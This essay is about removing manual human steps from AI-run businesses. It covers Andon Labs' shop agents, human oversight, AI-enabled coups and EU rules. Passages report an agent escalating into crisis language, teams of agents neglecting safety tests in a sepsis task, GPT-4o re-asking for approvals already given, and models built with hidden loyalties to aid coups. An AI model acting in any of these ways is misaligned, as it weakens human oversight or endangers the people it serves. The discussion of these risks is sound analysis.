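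The artist who painted the shop's mural did not know at first that the client, Luna, was an AI. The artist opposes AI on environmental grounds, found the experience "a bit demoralizing and depressing", and asked NBC News for anonymity in case Luna retaliated. The artist still finished the mural, which shows that a worker may put up with this much discomfort rather than turn down paid work.

A worker can also be blamed for a machine's failure. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment five years after the crash, although the car's system had failed to identify Herzberg and brake, as RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) notes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.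 An owner who declares the stocker a safety control, but provides no training, authority or extra pay, puts the stocker in the same position on a small scale.

The operator's inattention was also predictable. People who supervise a largely autonomous machine get bored and stop paying attention, and the machine may act too fast for them to challenge it, according to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*.

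Trusting a human check too much can do more damage than having no check. Suppose the owner of the invented shop limits the agent to $80 an order and nobody reviews its purchases. Twenty bad orders a month then cost at most $1,600. The owner hires a reviewer, feels safe, and raises the limit to $800. If the reviewer catches half the bad orders, the other ten can cost up to $8,000.

### The refund crisis

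Waiting for a person can also cause new faults in an agent. In one of Andon Labs' vending deployments, a chief-executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 managed two other agents. One evening, while customers waited for staff to pay their refunds, the chief-executive agent recorded that its request for help had gone unanswered for more than 30 minutes. It called this an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS", decided that the business could not continue, and wrote many more entries in the same style.

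The outburst was in the agent's reasoning and in the notes and tasks it created, which Andon Labs calls practically meaningless. Andon Labs doesn't report that any customer received such a message, and it saw no model take a power-seeking action to match the language. But it warns that in extreme cases agents feel such urgency that they stop using their tools efficiently, and that this style of language increases the risk of a catastrophic misunderstanding.

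The delay probably triggered the crisis but wasn't its whole cause. Andon Labs found that agents' language tends to escalate as they read their own output and each other's. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the chief executive agent promised "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION", even though there had been no delay. A model less prone to escalation might have told the customers that refunds would arrive the next day.

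The process also had a gap, because the agent apparently didn't know when to expect a reply. In its notes, the agent treated half an hour of silence as permanent. An operator that keeps a manual step could tell the agent how long a reply normally takes, what to say to customers in the meantime, and whom to contact if no one answers.

Refunds also suit partial automation, since the manual step may have delayed customers without protecting anyone. Software could immediately pay refunds of up to $10, within a daily limit, and leave larger claims to a person.

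### Andon Labs' "mirage"

Andon Labs says it builds organisations without humans in the loop. In its Y Combinator profile, it calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" but does not explain why. In the post announcing the opening of its San Francisco shop, quoted by Blooloop, it predicts that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" as the work continues. The company expects such businesses to come regardless, and says it would rather run them first and monitor every interaction.

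Its 2025 safety report suggests a reason for the prediction. Staff could not read everything the agents wrote to themselves, each other and their tools, and the share people can read shrinks as the number of agents grows.

The word "mirage" doesn't fit Andon Labs' own deployments well. People stopped the purchase of the $5 MacBooks and the email to MIT, approved significant purchases in San Francisco, and reviewed the first dismissal. The company has kept manual steps where a mistake would be expensive or hurt somebody.

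The company's practice and its prediction are compatible if human checks work now but will fail later. Anthropic's test of approval requests gives some support for that, since testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after they had seen 50 requests. People could keep up for longer by checking only irreversible actions. But if agents took a million actions in the time they now take 1,000, the number of irreversible ones would grow from eight to 8,000, and the company's prediction would look much more plausible.

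### Cooperation as a check on power

Soldiers, tax officials and police clerks also carry out manual steps, and a government that wants to do something terrible needs many of them to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need has long protected societies, because people can refuse, leak a plan or work slowly. AI systems that do the same jobs could remove that protection.

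They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Such a refusal mattered in August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to take power and officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. The Soviet state employed those officers to carry out assaults, so their reluctance was an incidental control. Many armies have since added a designed control by requiring soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders.

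It isn't obvious how reliable the protection is. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. These figures may understate the protection, since they leave out every plot that ended early because the plotters could not find enough people to join. Those plots may be most of the ones that the need for cooperation stops.

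People have also cooperated in mass murder. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that even the worst regimes depended on people, and that this dependence left people some influence and brought down systems that failed to support basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't assume that anyone is plotting. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour. A state that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. If it lived on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues note that this protection is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". Similarly, a shop owner who has always had a human purchaser may not notice the protection that person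 provides.

Oil states offer a partial test because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue without taxing many workers. Some political scientists find that oil makes democracy less likely, but others dispute this. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. If AI has a similar effect, institutions that exist before the change may matter a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the change will come quickly. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws adapt slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect many jobs to consist of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. The people in those jobs could still refuse to take part in abuses.

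A plot that uses AI systems might involve far fewer people, though. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. If 10,000 clerks take part, somebody almost certainly will expose it. If 50 supervisors of AI systems take part instead, the chance that anyone does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Slow adoption gives a society time to notice this drop in the chance of exposure, but does not prevent it.

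Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse, but people who expect to lose their influence may organise against the change long before it is complete. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers change the outcome by acting on what they expect.

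The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that leverage when AI can do the work. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people.

AI systems could also refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to help with coups, and to audit them for hidden loyalties. A model that reliably refused might be a better check than a frightened conscript. But 10,000 copies of one model are less independent than 10,000 people, and whoever retrained the model could change every copy at once. The three therefore also recommend that no single person or supplier control too much of a country's military AI.

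### Reviewing a step before removing it

Knowing why a manual step was introduced is not enough to justify removing it, because the step may also be an incidental control. The writer G. K. Chesterton proposed a version of this test in *The Thing* (1929), where he advised against letting a reformer clear away a seemingly useless fence until the reformer can explain what it is for. A shop owner could pass that test by explaining that a person stocks the shelves because robots used to be too expensive. That reason is correct and no longer applies, but it doesn't explain what the person has been preventing.

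Process industries have a stricter practice called management of change. In 1974, workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a damaged reactor from a row and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody with the right training checked the design, partly because the company hadn't replaced its works engineer. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people.

Since 1992, US rules have required plants with highly hazardous chemicals to review a change before they make it. Plants must record the technical basis for the change, its effects on safety, health and operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts. Britain's safety regulator asks companies with major hazards to review reorganisations and staff cuts in a similar way.

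The US rules exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same specification as the old one. A robot can easily seem to qualify. If the stocker's job description is to put delivered goods on the right shelf, a robot that does so meets the specification in full, even if it never asks why there are 1,000 toilet seat covers. An owner who borrows the method should therefore drop the exemption whenever a machine replaces a person.

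A small business could get through a review in an afternoon:

1. Follow one order from the request to the shelf, and write down everyone who reads it, touches it or waits for it. Include suppliers and couriers.
2. Ask each person what they have queried, corrected or sent back in the past year, and compare their answers with the records of returns and cancelled orders.
3. Decide which of these mistakes would matter, and whether somebody else would catch them anyway.
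4. For each protection worth keeping, set up a substitute and test it before removing the step.
5. Name one person who answers for the result, and fix a date to look at it again.

Workers may exaggerate how much they prevent if they think their jobs depend on the answer, so the records matter. Workers may also leave out corrections they have forgotten or never thought of as corrections, such as putting back the wrong brand of milk for years.

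### Deliberate pauses and a responsible agent

An agent can pause for a missing fact or permission even when no person is doing the job. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) tested this in 144 simulated office and server tasks. In 120 of them, the agent lacked information or permission it needed. A user might say "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. In the other 24, the user had supplied the necessary information and permission.

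The software sat between the agent and its tools. It checked that the agent had every required detail and that the system was in the state the agent assumed. A separate model then judged whether the user had clearly approved the action. Across seven models, the software and the models' own refusals together blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions, while the agents still completed 75% to 92% of the authorised ones.

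Telling the agents to be careful worked much less predictably. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks without that instruction but only one with it, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With the software checks, it completed 22. The sample of authorised tasks is small and several of the models are now old, but the difference for GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

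In the invented shop, software that blocked 90% of bad orders would stop 18 of the 20. If it also held up 8% to 25% of the 980 good ones, someone would have to handle about 80 to 245 needless pauses a month. The number would probably be lower in practice, because the authorised test tasks closely resembled the hazardous ones, whereas most milk orders don't resemble bad orders. A check for missing details would also let through an order for 120 eggs if it was complete and properly approved.

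When several agents share a job, each may rely on the others to keep the whole job safe. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but behaved less in line with their training. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

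In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, and a missed case was fatal. The agents could not meet both their safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and their cost goal, so they had to choose between them. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers.

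With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 test patients with sepsis than the single agent's did, a difference of 59 percentage points. The agents in the team tested the finished program less often, noticed the danger less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Across the five models, these three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

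Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve for safety, and one agent became responsible for it, with the power to change any part of the program. This remedy was also the most reliable in a second task, recommending news articles, though the link to shared responsibility was weaker there. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

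A shop with one agent to order goods and another to direct the robot divides the work in the same way. The ordering agent may assume that somebody will check the delivery, and the stocking agent may assume that somebody approved the order. A human stocker at least saw both the delivery and the full storeroom, although the baristas in Stockholm show that this achieves little without authority. The owner could make one agent, or preferably one person, responsible for the whole chain, with the power to stop an order at any point.

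### A robot for the invented shop

Suppose the invented shop now wants to replace its stocker with a robot and keep its human purchaser. Bad orders that reach the shelf would rise from eight to ten a month. If the two extra mistakes waste $30 each, the owner should buy the robot once it saves more than $60 a month after its own costs. If one of them could put recalled baby food on the shelf, the owner shouldn't rely on the average cost and should check deliveries against recall notices, with or without the robot.

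The review finds that the stocker did five useful things besides stocking:

| What the stocker did | Possible substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the storeroom was full | Block reorders of anything with more than a month's sales in stock | New products, which have no sales history |
| Questioned strange products | A second person approves anything the shop has never sold | A familiar product in an absurd quantity |
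| Left evening deliveries until morning | A waiting period before the robot unpacks, except for chilled food | Mistakes that nobody looks for overnight |
| Could shelve only so much in a day | A weekly spending cap | A bad purchase that fits under the cap |
| Sent wrong goods back | A right of return, agreed with the wholesaler | Fresh food and small suppliers |

The spending cap needs the most thought. The agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom could place orders of up to $80, but a limit on each order doesn't limit the total, and it didn't stop the agent from giving its stock away. According to Petersson, Luna's cap was about $100,000, the shop's entire budget, so it could prevent little except debt. A cap of one and a half times an ordinary week's spending would let the shop prepare for a busy weekend and still stop a runaway agent within days.

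Some substitutes are not worth adding. The purchaser already reads each order, so the simplest improvement is to show the number in stock beside the "buy" button, which gives the purchaser some of the information the stocker had. If this raised the purchaser's catch rate from 50% to 60%, eight bad orders a month would get through, as many as before the robot arrived.

Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a copy of the business in parallel and see where it fails. The shop could similarly keep the stocker for a month after the robot starts. The stocker would list every delivery they would have queried, before seeing what the new rules had caught. The owner could plant a few mistakes in case few real ones occur that month. If the stocker's list contains nothing important that the rules missed, the owner can drop the manual step with some confidence.

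### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

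Recruiting, monitoring and dismissing workers are on the Act's high-risk list, so an agent like Mona, which advertised for staff for the Stockholm café, would probably fall under these rules and need a competent overseer. Ordering stock is not on the list, so the Act would not require an overseer for a purchase of 6,000 napkins. This difference seems about right, because a bad hiring decision can harm applicants, while a bad order mainly harms the business.

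Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU then moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU data-protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A café owner who let an agent dismiss a barista with no human involvement could break that law today.

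A shop robot will also have to meet the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Most machines must have an emergency stop. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. A supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines from a distance. These rules would cover the cleaning robot that wandered out of the shop in Shanghai, but they would not prevent a robot from shelving 999 toilet seat covers.
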